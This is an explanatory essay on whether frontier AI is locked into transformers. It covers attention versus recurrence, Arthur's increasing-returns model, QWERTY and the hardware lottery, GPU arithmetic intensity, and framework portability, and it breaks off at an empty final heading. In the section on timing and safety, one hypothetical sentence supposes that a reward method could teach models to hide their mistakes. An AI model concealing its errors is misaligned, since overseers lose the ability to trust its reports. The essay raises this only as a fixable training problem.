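# Path dependence in deep learning: is AI locked into large transformers trained at scale?

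## How frontier AI is built today, and what could be locked in

Path dependence means that the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones. Economists and historians use the idea to explain why an industry may settle on one design and stay with it for decades. The same question arises in artificial intelligence, where nearly all of the most capable ("frontier") systems are transformers, a type of neural network, trained with very large amounts of computation. This may be because nothing else works as well, or because so many chips, programs, skills and investments have built up around the transformer since 2017 that a developer who switched would be worse off, even if a better design existed.

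Switching cost is what an adopter must spend or give up to move from one technology to another. It includes the cost of rewriting a company's software for a new design, but not what the company paid to train last year's model, because that money is gone whichever design it picks next. Lock-in is a state in which adopters keep choosing one technology because switching would cost each of them more than it would return. This can happen even if a switch would benefit all developers together, because it might still leave the first company to try it worse off.

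### Networks, weights and tokens

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A network's architecture defines which operations it applies, in what order and with what connections. Training then sets the values of the weights, which the architecture leaves open.

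Developers train networks by gradient descent. The training program runs an example through the network and measures how wrong the output is as a single number, the loss L. For each weight w it works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Developers don't specify which features the network should look for; it learns them through the optimisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the field, gives the example of an image model, whose first layers might learn to detect edges while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Developers therefore end up with a working system but no explanation of how it works, which is the source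 of much of the concern about safety.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens to translate between English and German. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gives a vocabulary of 262,000 for Gemma 4, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. In next-token prediction, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is about 2.3 if p is 10% and 0.7 if p is 50%. To write, the model picks a token using its own probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

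### Attention and recurrence

A network that predicts text has to carry information from one token to another. Attention and recurrence are the two main ways to do it.

An attention layer starts from a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and computes three new vectors from it, called the query, the key and the value. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with every key, which gives each position a relevance score. It divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values under those weights. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

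Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula divides by √dₖ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make softmax's gradients almost vanish, which would stall training. They also noted that the dot product runs much faster than an older formula that needs a similar amount of computation in theory, because programmers had already written highly optimised code for multiplying matrices. This is a small example of what the computer scientist Sara Hooker later called the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software.

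A transformer stacks many layers, each pairing attention with a small network that processes every position separately. During training, a mask stops each position from drawing on later ones, so the model cannot copy the next token instead of predicting it. A single pass over a text yields a prediction at every position.

A recurrent layer reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory of fixed size, the state h. At each step t it computes

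hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ

where xₜ is the current input, A sets how much of the old state survives and B sets how the input enters it. If A were simply 0.9, the trace of a token would shrink to about 35% after ten steps and to half a percent after fifty. State-space layers, the modern kind, let A and B vary with the input, so that the layer can hold on to one token for a long time and drop another immediately.

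Attention needs more computation than a recurrent layer when the text is long enough. It compares every token with every other, so for n tokens with vectors of length d it needs on the order of n²·d operations, and doubling the text quadruples the work. Vaswani and colleagues give a figure of n·d² for the recurrent layers of 2017, so doubling the text only doubles their work. The ratio of attention's operations to a recurrent layer's is therefore n/d. Vaswani and colleagues were translating sentences, and their basic model had a d of 512. With that d, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, but nearly 200 times as many for a document of 100,000 tokens.

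A transformer also needs memory to store the key and value of every earlier token as it generates text. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026), a study of recurrent memory, explains that this gives attention direct access to everything that came before, but the memory required grows in proportion to the length of the text. A recurrent state stays the same size, so it has to blur or discard some information.

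| | Attention layer | Recurrent layer (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations for n tokens | about n²·d | about n·d² |
| Steps that must wait for one another in training | a constant number | n |
| Longest path between two tokens | a constant number of steps | up to n steps |
| Memory while generating | grows with n | fixed |

Of the differences in the table, the one in the row on waiting probably mattered most to the transformer's early success. An older recurrent network had to finish one token before starting the next, which wastes a chip designed to do thousands of calculations at once. The transformer's advantage has since narrowed. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026), the latest in a line of state-space designs, describes how to rewrite a recurrence of the form above as a matrix multiplication, so that it too can train in parallel.

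### Five layers of commitment

A company that builds a frontier AI system makes five commitments, though people often use "the transformer" as shorthand for all of them. From the most basic upward, they are learning from data with neural networks, reliance on scale, the transformer, word-by-word generation, and a particular training recipe. A developer can change any of them while keeping the more basic ones. They are ordered roughly by how much a developer would have to redo to change them, not by when they arose; recurrent models were already generating text word by word before the transformer was introduced in 2017. Widespread use proves little about any of the five, because developers would all use the same thing whether it was the best available or second-best and too expensive to leave.

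The commitment to **learning from data** displaced an earlier one, in which programmers wrote many AI systems as explicit rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, with succeeding at tasks where those methods had failed. Deep learning replaced hand-written rules even though they were the established approach and people had built their expertise and careers on them. Its real superiority explains part of the switch, but the hardware also changed. Neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition around 2012, after researchers had moved the training to chips built for video-game graphics, which happened to suit the arithmetic. Whether a rule-based or mixed design would still perform worse with a present-day budget remains an open question.

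**Reliance on scale.** Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in 3.5 days on eight graphics chips (GPUs), or 28 chip-days. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Using 100,000 chips for two months comes to six million chip-days, and today's chips are much faster. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Models then and now are neural networks, so the commitment to scale is separate from the commitment to neural networks. Developers have reason to keep scaling because scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation, have made the gains fairly predictable. A company with large data centres also has little to gain from a method that would leave them unused.

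**The transformer.** Lahoti and colleagues trained a network of state-space layers with 1.5 billion weights, and its average accuracy on a set of language tests was 2.2 percentage points higher than that of a transformer of the same size. Frontier models are far larger. At larger sizes, developers have mostly combined the two designs in hybrid models, which mix attention with layers that need less compute, and Lahoti and colleagues cite several that match pure transformers with much greater efficiency. Gemini 3 Pro is still a transformer, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), though a sparse one that uses only part of its weights for each token. Attention may persist because direct access to the whole text is worth the extra compute. But Lahoti and colleagues also report that earlier recurrent layers, though efficient in theory, left much of the chip idle when generating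 text, which may be due as much to the chips and the code as to recurrence.

**Word-by-word generation.** In June 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that starts from a block of 256 random tokens and refines the whole block in parallel until it reads as text. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, report that this makes generation up to four times as fast on dedicated GPUs. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes the network as a fine-tuned Gemma 4, so it is still a transformer. It also still produces longer texts in order, one block after another. Google could start from a model it had already trained, which suggests that moving away from token-by-token generation costs much less than a new training run. If developers keep generating one token at a time, output quality could be a bigger reason than the cost of switching.

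**The training recipe.** Developers first pre-train a model on large amounts of data, for a language model mainly by next-token prediction. They then post-train it, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Most progress used to come from larger pre-training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Many models now learn to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, with rewards for solutions that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. The Gemma Team added such a thinking mode to Gemma 4 and kept a transformer that generates text token by token. Since developers revise their recipe this quickly, it cannot be very hard for them to leave the old one. The sequence of pre-training followed by post-training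 has changed less, and it is harder to tell whether developers keep it because it works well or out of habit.

### Where Google DeepMind draws the line

Predictions that "the current paradigm" will last depend on which of these commitments the phrase includes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, April 2025) defines it by three ideas: that scaling up computation and data is important, that learning and search are the central means of turning both into capabilities, and that algorithmic innovations matter because they let learning and search use computation and data more efficiently.

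The definition does not mention attention. Shah and colleagues give two examples of the paradigm: large language models, and deep reinforcement learning with search of the kind that mastered Go in 2016, a year before the transformer existed. They also include the tools and agent software that developers build around models. A laboratory could therefore replace every attention layer and generate text in blocks without leaving the paradigm. Their argument that the paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future is compatible with the transformer disappearing, and the spread of hybrid models is not evidence against it. But the definition is so broad that almost any new architecture that learns from data would count as an algorithmic innovation, and little could fall outside it unless developers abandoned learning or scale.

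### Why the timing matters for safety

Evidence that a technology is harmful tends to arrive after people have committed to it. David Collingridge (1980) called this the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can steer it easily but cannot foresee its social effects. By the time they can see the effects, the economy and daily life have grown around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, attributes the early ignorance to effects becoming visible only as people build a technology into products, deploy them and scale them up. More study in advance would therefore be of limited help, and Collingridge did not rely on better forecasting to solve the problem.

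How serious the dilemma is for AI depends on which commitment causes the harm. If testers find that a certain way of rewarding models teaches them to hide their mistakes, the developer can change the reward in the next round of post-training. If the problem is instead that nobody can establish what a large learned network will do in unfamiliar conditions, it comes from learning from data, at the bottom of the stack. Fixing that, for example with a network that is interpretable by design (built so that people can follow its internal computation), could mean giving up trained models, software and expertise together.

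Replacing attention with state-space layers would not obviously make models easier to interpret, because those layers also consist of learned weights. It might even make models slightly harder to interpret. Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that attention could make models more interpretable, since many of the attention patterns they saw seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

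## How increasing returns can fix a technology in place

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that technologies become harder to change as people build around them. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) how this can happen even when every buyer chooses sensibly and nobody tries to keep rivals out. His explanation was increasing returns to adoption, where a technology becomes a better choice as more people adopt it.

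Returns can increase because makers learn from experience. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once real designs had flown. Returns may also increase because users benefit from one another, as railways do when connecting lines have the same gauge. Returns don't increase for every technology. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because suitable dam sites become scarce.

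Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both, but once far more drivers happen to be using one side, everyone has a good reason to join them. Nobody could have predicted which side from the drivers' preferences, since they had none, and paying a few drivers to switch afterwards would not change which side the rest use.

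### Two technologies and a random queue

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, published the standard version of his model. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated machine. People adopt one at a time, and each keeps what they choose. Half of them favour A and half favour B, and they arrive in random order. A person's payoff from a technology is a base amount plus a bonus for every earlier adopter of that technology. In the figures that Douglas Puffert gives in a survey of path dependence, the base is 10 for a person's favourite and 8 for the other, and the bonus is 0.1. If n_A people have already adopted A and n_B have adopted B, the payoffs are:

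| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who favours A | 10 + 0.1·n_A | 8 + 0.1·n_B |
| Person who favours B | 8 + 0.1·n_A | 10 + 0.1·n_B |

Someone who favours B will still choose A if

8 + 0.1·n_A > 10 + 0.1·n_B

which simplifies to n_A − n_B > 20. In general, the lead has to exceed the difference in base payoffs divided by the bonus per adopter, so a bonus twice as large would halve the lead required. Once A is 21 adopters ahead, even people who would have preferred B choose A, and the lead can only grow. The same is true of B. This is lock-in, although nobody in the model ever switches. It works through newcomers, each of whom would lose by choosing the technology with fewer users.

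Until then people simply choose their favourites, so each arrival moves A's lead up or down by one with equal probability. The lead follows a random walk that ends at +21 or −21, assuming that people who face an exact tie stay with their favourite. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, treats this as the old problem of gambler's ruin, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until he either goes broke or reaches his target. At any point, A's chance of winning is the average of its chances one step higher and one step lower. It therefore rises in equal steps, from 0 at −21 to 1 at +21:

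P(A wins from a lead of x) = (x + 21)/42

From an even start this is 21/42, or one half. With a head start of 10 it is 31/42, about 74%. Ten early customers who arrived by chance therefore help A a lot, even though A is no better than B. With constant returns, the early lead would not matter, because the shares would drift towards half each as more people arrived.

Accidents matter more when adopters are more evenly divided. If 55% of them favour A, its chance of winning from an even start is 98.5%, and it is still 89% if B begins ten adopters ahead. Lock-in also requires the bonus to keep growing for long enough. If it stopped at 1.5, after 15 adopters, it could never make up for a difference of 2 in the base payoffs, and both technologies would survive. Arthur accepts that technologies can share a market when the gains from learning run out. Lock-in to transformers therefore depends partly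 on whether further work keeps adding to their advantage or developers have already learned most of what there is to learn.

Lock-in gets more expensive to undo as the lead grows. Suppose A is 100 ahead, which makes its bonus 10 higher than B's. A government would have to pay just over 8 to get a person who favours B to choose it, because that person's own preference is worth 2, and just over 12 to persuade a person who favours A. If it paid every new arrival to choose B, it would spend about 480 on the next 80 adopters to bring A's lead down to 20. If it then stopped paying, A would still win 41 times out of 42. Arthur compares such policies to standing on a razor's edge, since small subsidies don't revive the losing technology and large ones drive out the winner.

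Increasing returns can also lead a market to adopt a technology that leaves people worse off. The example above doesn't show this, because neither technology in it is better for everyone, but Arthur showed it with different payoffs, which Puffert reproduces. Each person gets 10 from A plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of A, or 4 from B plus 0.3 for every earlier adopter of B. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and everyone after that chooses A too. But B would be as good as A if each had 30 earlier adopters. A hundred people who all choose A receive about 1,500 in total, while a hundred who all chose B would have received about 1,900. Chance plays no part in this result, because everyone has the same preferences and the order of arrival makes no difference.

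### When nobody knows which option is better

In Arthur's model, adopters know how much each technology would benefit them when they choose. With a new technology, people usually have to find out by trying it. The economist Robin Cowan modeled this in a 1987 thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*. In the model, using a technology both improves it and provides information about how good it is. Mathematicians call such choices bandit problems, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose odds a gambler can learn only by playing.

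People can give up on the better option after a single failure. Suppose everyone knows that option A works half the time. Option B is new and works either 70% or 30% of the time, which people consider equally likely. The first person is indifferent and tries B. If it fails, the probability that B is the 70% kind falls to 30%, and its expected success rate falls to 42%. The next person therefore chooses A. So does everyone after that, because using A provides no new information about B.

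Even if B is the better technology, it has a 30% chance of failing on the first try. It might also do well at first and then have a run of failures. Altogether, the chance that people abandon it for good is 3/7, or about 43%. Further trials of B would help everyone who came later, but each person would rather let someone else run them.

A central authority could order more trials. Cowan found that this leads to better results than the free market, but even an authority with complete control could still end up with the inferior technology. In simulations, stronger learning effects led to earlier lock-in and made the inferior technology more likely to win. The thesis applies the model to the light-water nuclear reactor, which came to dominate the world market despite mounting evidence that it was inferior.

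A single organisation can get stuck with a technology even when it has no other adopters to follow. In the model in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996), a user becomes more productive with a technology the longer it works with it. Switching to a better technology temporarily reduces this expertise, and larger leaps reduce it more. The expected drop in productivity may stop the user from switching at all. An AI laboratory with years of experience in training transformers could stay with them for this reason even if it had no competitors.

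### Why a design outlasts the equipment

A design can outlast the equipment that first used it. Puffert notes that the world's most common railway gauge goes back to horse-drawn coal carts, although none of the original equipment is still in use. Railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones.

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) gives three conditions that together can hold a design in place: the parts of a system depend on one another, the system gets cheaper to use as more people share it, and investments in it are hard to reverse. His example is the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine around 1870 to stop its typebars (the metal arms that carried the letters) from jamming. Rival machines soon avoided the problem, and at the start of the 1880s the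 United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters.

Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its inventors designed it for QWERTY from the beginning. Offices now had more reason to buy machines with a layout that trained typists knew, and typists had more reason to learn a layout that many offices used. Every new QWERTY typist and machine therefore made the layout more attractive to both groups. Typists could not easily retrain, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted. Between 1895 and 1905, even the main producers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY.

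David argues that machines adapted to people's habits, rather than the reverse, because of the difference in conversion costs. The same reasoning applies to any system with several parts. People will change the part that is easiest to change, and may do so even if another part is the source of the problem. In AI, if new chips take longer to develop than new architectures, researchers have a reason to fit their architectures to the chips.

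### Can a market stay with the wrong technology?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but they doubt that markets stay with a bad choice when a better one is known and affordable. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, using the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax.

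In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. VHS's win over Betamax would be an example if the two formats were equally good. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the choice but could not have known better at the time. This would be the case if Betamax had turned out to be superior only after everyone had bought VHS. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better option, or could have found out about it, and could have had it for less than it was worth, but did not choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis call this kind of inefficiency remediable and argue that only this kind amounts to a market error.

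They expect these errors to be rare because someone could make money by correcting them. In Arthur's example, everyone chooses A although B would eventually pay more. If someone owned B, they could pay the first person 6 to choose it, the second 5.7, and so on. After 20 adopters and about 63 in subsidies, B would need no further subsidy. B would pay the first hundred adopters almost 400 more in total than A, so the owner could recover the subsidies by charging later users and still leave them better off.

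The real history of video recorders fits this argument rather well. Betamax went on sale in April 1975, about two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in the United States in the summer of 1977. But VHS could record for longer, which buyers cared about, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax there by more than two to one.

The QWERTY keyboard is a harder case. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed the most dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and that they cited studies putting its advantage at 2–6% at most. QWERTY is therefore a poor example of an expensive mistake. But the criticism doesn't undermine most of David's account of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers could have trained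 typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that any did.

Their argument about profit also depends on someone owning the technology. Arthur assumed that nobody owned the competing technologies, which may better describe a published AI architecture. If a company spent heavily to establish a new architecture, its competitors might get much of the benefit. It could keep the design secret, but then it would have to build up the software and expertise alone.

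David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that path dependence describes a process in which early events select one of several stable outcomes, whether or not that outcome is efficient. He also objected to Liebowitz and Margolis's definition of lock-in to a remediable error, which requires a gain that exceeds every switching cost, including the cost of getting everyone to agree. Rational people would already have taken such a gain, he argued, so examples will be "as scarce as hens' teeth". David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this style of argument circular because it treats the survival of a technology as evidence that nothing better was worth adopting.

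David adds that the earlier choice may itself have created the costs of escape. Staying with a technology can be right now because leaving would be too expensive, even if people could have avoided that expense by waiting. Liebowitz and Margolis count remedies that were available in the past, but only if people knew, or could have known, that the alternative was better. David thinks people can partly decide how much they know. Governments can pay for more information and try to delay commitments that are hard to reverse until it arrives. He does not conclude that governments should pick the winning technology themselves.

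The disagreement is hardest to settle where an alternative was never developed. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss the claim that electric cars would now be better than petrol cars if manufacturers had worked on them since 1900. They point out that nobody can refute this, because nobody knows what that research would have discovered. Any claim that a neglected AI architecture would have overtaken the transformer with the same investment has the same weakness. But if nobody funded a test of the alternative, the lack of proof that it would have won is not much evidence that the transformer is better.

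### Three questions for a supposed lock-in

Someone who suspects that AI is locked in to an inferior design can ask three questions:

1. **Do returns increase?** Each use of the design would have to make the next one more worthwhile, by enough to outweigh a rival's advantages. If it doesn't, developers can be expected to move when something better appears.
2. **Was a better option available?** If not, the design may be locked in without doing any harm.
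3. **Could people have known about the better option, and reached it at a cost worth paying?** If not, the outcome is unfortunate, but it is not a market error.

The answer to the third question depends on when it is asked. A change that was affordable when the transformer was new may be too expensive now, and a cheap way to convert existing models could make it affordable again.

The answer also depends on who pays, because a developer could lose money by adopting a safer design that would mainly benefit the public, even if society as a whole would gain. The profit motive that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on would then be too weak to prompt the switch, unless customers or governments were willing to pay for the safety. David criticises them for overlooking the difference between remedies that private parties can arrange and remedies that require public action.

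## How chips and software decide which research ideas succeed

In Cowan's model, people can abandon the better technology after one unlucky trial. AI researchers run a further risk, because every test of a new idea also tests the computer that runs it. If the computer is bad at the calculations the idea needs, the idea will look worse than it is. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that this has happened repeatedly in the history of computing.

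Merit still matters in this lottery, but Hooker argues that an idea needs several things to go right at once and can fail if just one is missing. Her earliest example is the programmable computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never finished it, partly because he had trouble making parts precise enough, and engineers had to rediscover ideas such as the stored program about a century later.

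### Neural networks before and after the graphics chip

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. By her account, backpropagation, which calculates how the loss depends on each weight, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns in every part of an image. Most of the ingredients of modern image recognition existed by then, but deep networks were not widely accepted until at least two decades later.

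Hooker blames most of the delay on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in ordinary computers. A CPU works through instructions largely in sequence and fetches data through a narrow channel to memory, whereas a deep network needs a vast number of simple multiplications, most of which could happen at the same time. Some researchers were already calling for parallel machines in the early 1980s. Engineers built a few, but most, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, were for AI based on logic rather than neural networks. Chips made specifically for neural networks followed in the 1990s but soon disappeared, because each new version required expensive custom silicon and there was no consumer market to pay for it.

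Video games provided that market for graphics processing units (GPUs), which apply the same simple arithmetic to many pixels at once. Researchers began training neural networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker illustrates the difference this made by comparing two systems that learned to recognise cats. Google's 2012 system used 16,000 CPU cores, and she writes that another team did the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

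The original papers show a slightly less dramatic difference. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes the Google system, which trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines. The system in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) needed three machines and a couple of days. Each machine had two quad-core processors and four GPUs, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. The GPU system was still far cheaper, with equipment costing about $20,000 compared with about $1 million for Google's, according to The Register (2013).

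Better chips were only part of the reason. Coates and colleagues found that their first GPU code ran at only 300 billion operations per second, on chips capable of more than a trillion. They then changed the network slightly so that blocks of neurons took input from the same patch of the image. This let them use a series of ordinary matrix multiplications, and the main calculation sped up to 885 billion operations per second. They had adapted the network to the chip, as Hooker's argument predicts.

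The history of neural networks is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can hold back an idea that works. It is weaker evidence of how long hardware alone delayed neural networks, because other things changed over the same decades. Le and colleagues, for example, trained on 10 million images downloaded from the internet, which nobody could have collected in 1989. The history is also biased, because we count neural networks as a lost opportunity only because they eventually succeeded, and a good idea that never got suitable hardware would look just like a bad one.

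### Programming languages

Hooker extends the argument to software. Until the mid-1990s, teachers expected AI students to master LISP or Prolog. Both languages handled logical expressions well, so they suited symbolic AI, which is based on hand-written rules, but neural networks were awkward to write in them. Neural network researchers mostly used low-level languages such as C++, and had no obviously suitable tool until Matlab added one in 1992. Software made for neural networks became common only in the 2000s, with packages such as Torch.

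Hooker concludes that the long popularity of symbolic AI is hard to separate from how well it fitted these tools. That popularity must also have helped produce the tools, since John McCarthy created LISP in the 1950s for symbolic AI, and computer makers later built machines to run it. This is how increasing returns normally work. Once LISP existed, it made further symbolic projects easier but didn't help with neural networks.

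### Why GPUs are fastest at multiplying matrices

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and fetching is often slower. Engineers therefore look at an operation's arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it performs per byte moved to or from memory. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares this with the chip's ratio of calculations per second to bytes per second. If the operation's intensity is lower, the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

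Take two square matrices with n rows and n columns, whose entries occupy two bytes each. Their product has n² entries, and each entry takes n multiplications and n additions, so the whole product takes 2n³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes. The intensity is

2n³ / 6n² = n/3

and it rises with the size of the matrix, because the chip uses every number it fetches n times. Adding two arrays is different. Each addition reads two numbers and writes one, so the chip performs one operation for every six bytes, and this stays at 1/6 however long the arrays are.

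NVIDIA's Rubin GPU can perform 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 22 trillion bytes per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. That is about 180 operations per byte moved. Multiplying two n × n matrices reaches this ratio when n is about 550, and the matrices in large language models are usually bigger. The following table compares some operations on such a chip, assuming all the data comes from main memory.

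| Operation on 16-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | 1,365 | 100% |
| Multiply a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by 64 vectors together | 62 | about 34% |
| Multiply a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by one vector | about 1 | about 0.5% |
| Add two arrays | 1/6 | about 0.1% |

An algorithm made of additions could therefore leave more than 99.9% of the chip's advertised speed unused. Part of this comes from physics, since any chip that keeps its data in a separate memory must spend time and energy moving it. The rest is a design choice. Since 2017 NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have included tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices, and, as NVIDIA's *Tensor Core Performance* points out, these speed up the arithmetic but not the memory. The V100, the first GPU to have them, could do about 140 operations in the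 time it took to move one byte to or from memory. Rubin can do more, so a program must now do more arithmetic on each byte it moves to keep the chip busy.

### Why transformers could use the whole chip

The same arithmetic explains much of the transformer's early advantage over older recurrent networks. During training, the whole text is already known. A transformer layer computes the queries, keys and values for every token from the output of the layer below, so it doesn't need to finish one token before starting the next. The program can stack the vectors of 4,096 tokens into one matrix and multiply it by the weights in a single operation. If each vector also has 4,096 numbers, this is the multiplication in the top row of the table.

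A classic recurrent layer must process tokens in order, so for one text it multiplies its weight matrix by a single vector 4,096 times in a row. The number of multiplications is the same as before, but the chip may have to fetch the weights again at every step, which puts this case in the third row of the table.

Programmers could reduce this problem by processing many texts at once, and about 200 would be enough to reach Rubin's ratio. They could also keep a small network's weights in the faster memory on the chip, which on the V100 lowers the required ratio from about 140 to 40. But neither method removes the 4,096 steps that must run one after another, so adding chips does little to shorten the time one text takes.

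Researchers made recurrence competitive again by rewriting it as matrix multiplication, as in the state-space layers of Lahoti and colleagues, so attention was not the only possible solution. This supports Hooker's view that fit with the hardware matters a great deal, but it also suggests that some ideas that fit poorly can be reworked.

### The cost of an unusual idea

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) describe their work on capsule networks, which did not suit the hardware. Capsule networks are an alternative to convolutional networks for recognising images. A capsule outputs a vector, whereas an ordinary neuron outputs a single number, and capsules in one layer pass their output to the next according to how well their predictions agree. Researchers hoped that such a network would represent how the parts of an object fit together and so recognise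 the object from a new angle.

Capsule operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips). To run quickly on these chips, an operation needs a kernel, a low-level program that carries it out efficiently on a particular chip. Experts had hand-tuned kernels for a small set of popular operations that did not include capsules. Compilers could write kernels automatically, but they were unreliable. When Barham and Isard tried one on an ordinary convolution, it searched for an hour and still produced a kernel eight times slower than it should have been. Another search beat hand-written code after about 17 minutes, but it covered only one of the many kernels a full network needs.

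The fastest practical implementation of capsules used operations that the standard software already supported, but it had to copy and rearrange about 100 times more data than the calculation required. Moving 100 times more bytes for the same arithmetic cuts a program's intensity by a factor of 100, so memory speed can limit even a calculation well suited to a GPU.

Barham and Isard also explain why the problem tends to persist. They wanted programmers to be able to refer to the dimensions of an array by name, such as "height" or "colour", rather than by position. But existing kernels require data in a fixed order, which makes named dimensions hard to add to a programming language. Kernel writers, in turn, have little reason to support named dimensions because no popular language uses them. The same kind of loop kept typists and typewriter makers on QWERTY.

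However, capsule networks are a poor example of a good idea ruined by bad hardware. Marchisio, Hanif and Shafique, in *CapsAcc*, designed a chip specifically to run them, and *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) reports that custom GPU code made their main operation four times faster. The networks still did not work on large image collections. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, traced this to the design. The networks were supposed to break an object down into a tree of parts, but the researchers found that they don't form such trees, and concluded that capsule networks of this kind most likely cannot grow beyond toy examples. Barham and Isard's experience shows that testing an unusual idea takes researchers a lot of effort, but this idea would probably have failed on any chip.

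### Moving software from one chip to another

Researchers usually reach the hardware through a framework, a library of ready-made functions for building and training networks. If a framework works well only on one kind of chip, its users are tied to that chip. To measure how serious this problem was, Hooker and several colleagues later tested the three main frameworks, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, on NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023, *The Grand Illusion*). They took about 65 functions from each framework, the 20 most used and a random sample of the others, and ran the framework's own tests on each. They counted a function as failing if it failed any of its tests.

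| Framework | Functions failing on GPU | Functions failing on TPU | Working functions that were slower on TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The 44% figure for PyTorch combines the 27% of functions that failed only some of their tests with the 17% that did not work at all. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. The slowdowns varied widely. A function that sorts numbers went from 0.16 milliseconds to almost a second, a slowdown of about 6,000 times, while convolution, a core operation of neural networks, took only about 1.5 times as long.

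These timings probably overstate the slowdown in real work. Mince and colleagues ran short tests, and they note that ordinary training involves long runs, in which a fixed delay at the start would matter much less. The failures are harder to dismiss, because even among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed on the TPU. Failure rates were also nearly identical on two generations of GPU, so newer hardware didn't help.

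The figures also describe software from 2022 and 2023 on chips from 2020 or earlier, and developers can repair most of what went wrong. In TensorFlow and JAX, the most common cause of failure was that nobody had written the function for that chip. JAX's developers designed it with TPUs in mind, but almost everything in it also worked on GPUs, which shows that good portability was already possible. The study therefore measures how far programmers had neglected some combinations of chip and framework, and it is stronger evidence of dependence on a supplier than of dependence on the transformer. It is relevant to new architectures mainly because they are more likely to need a function that few people have used before.

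### Luck or merit?

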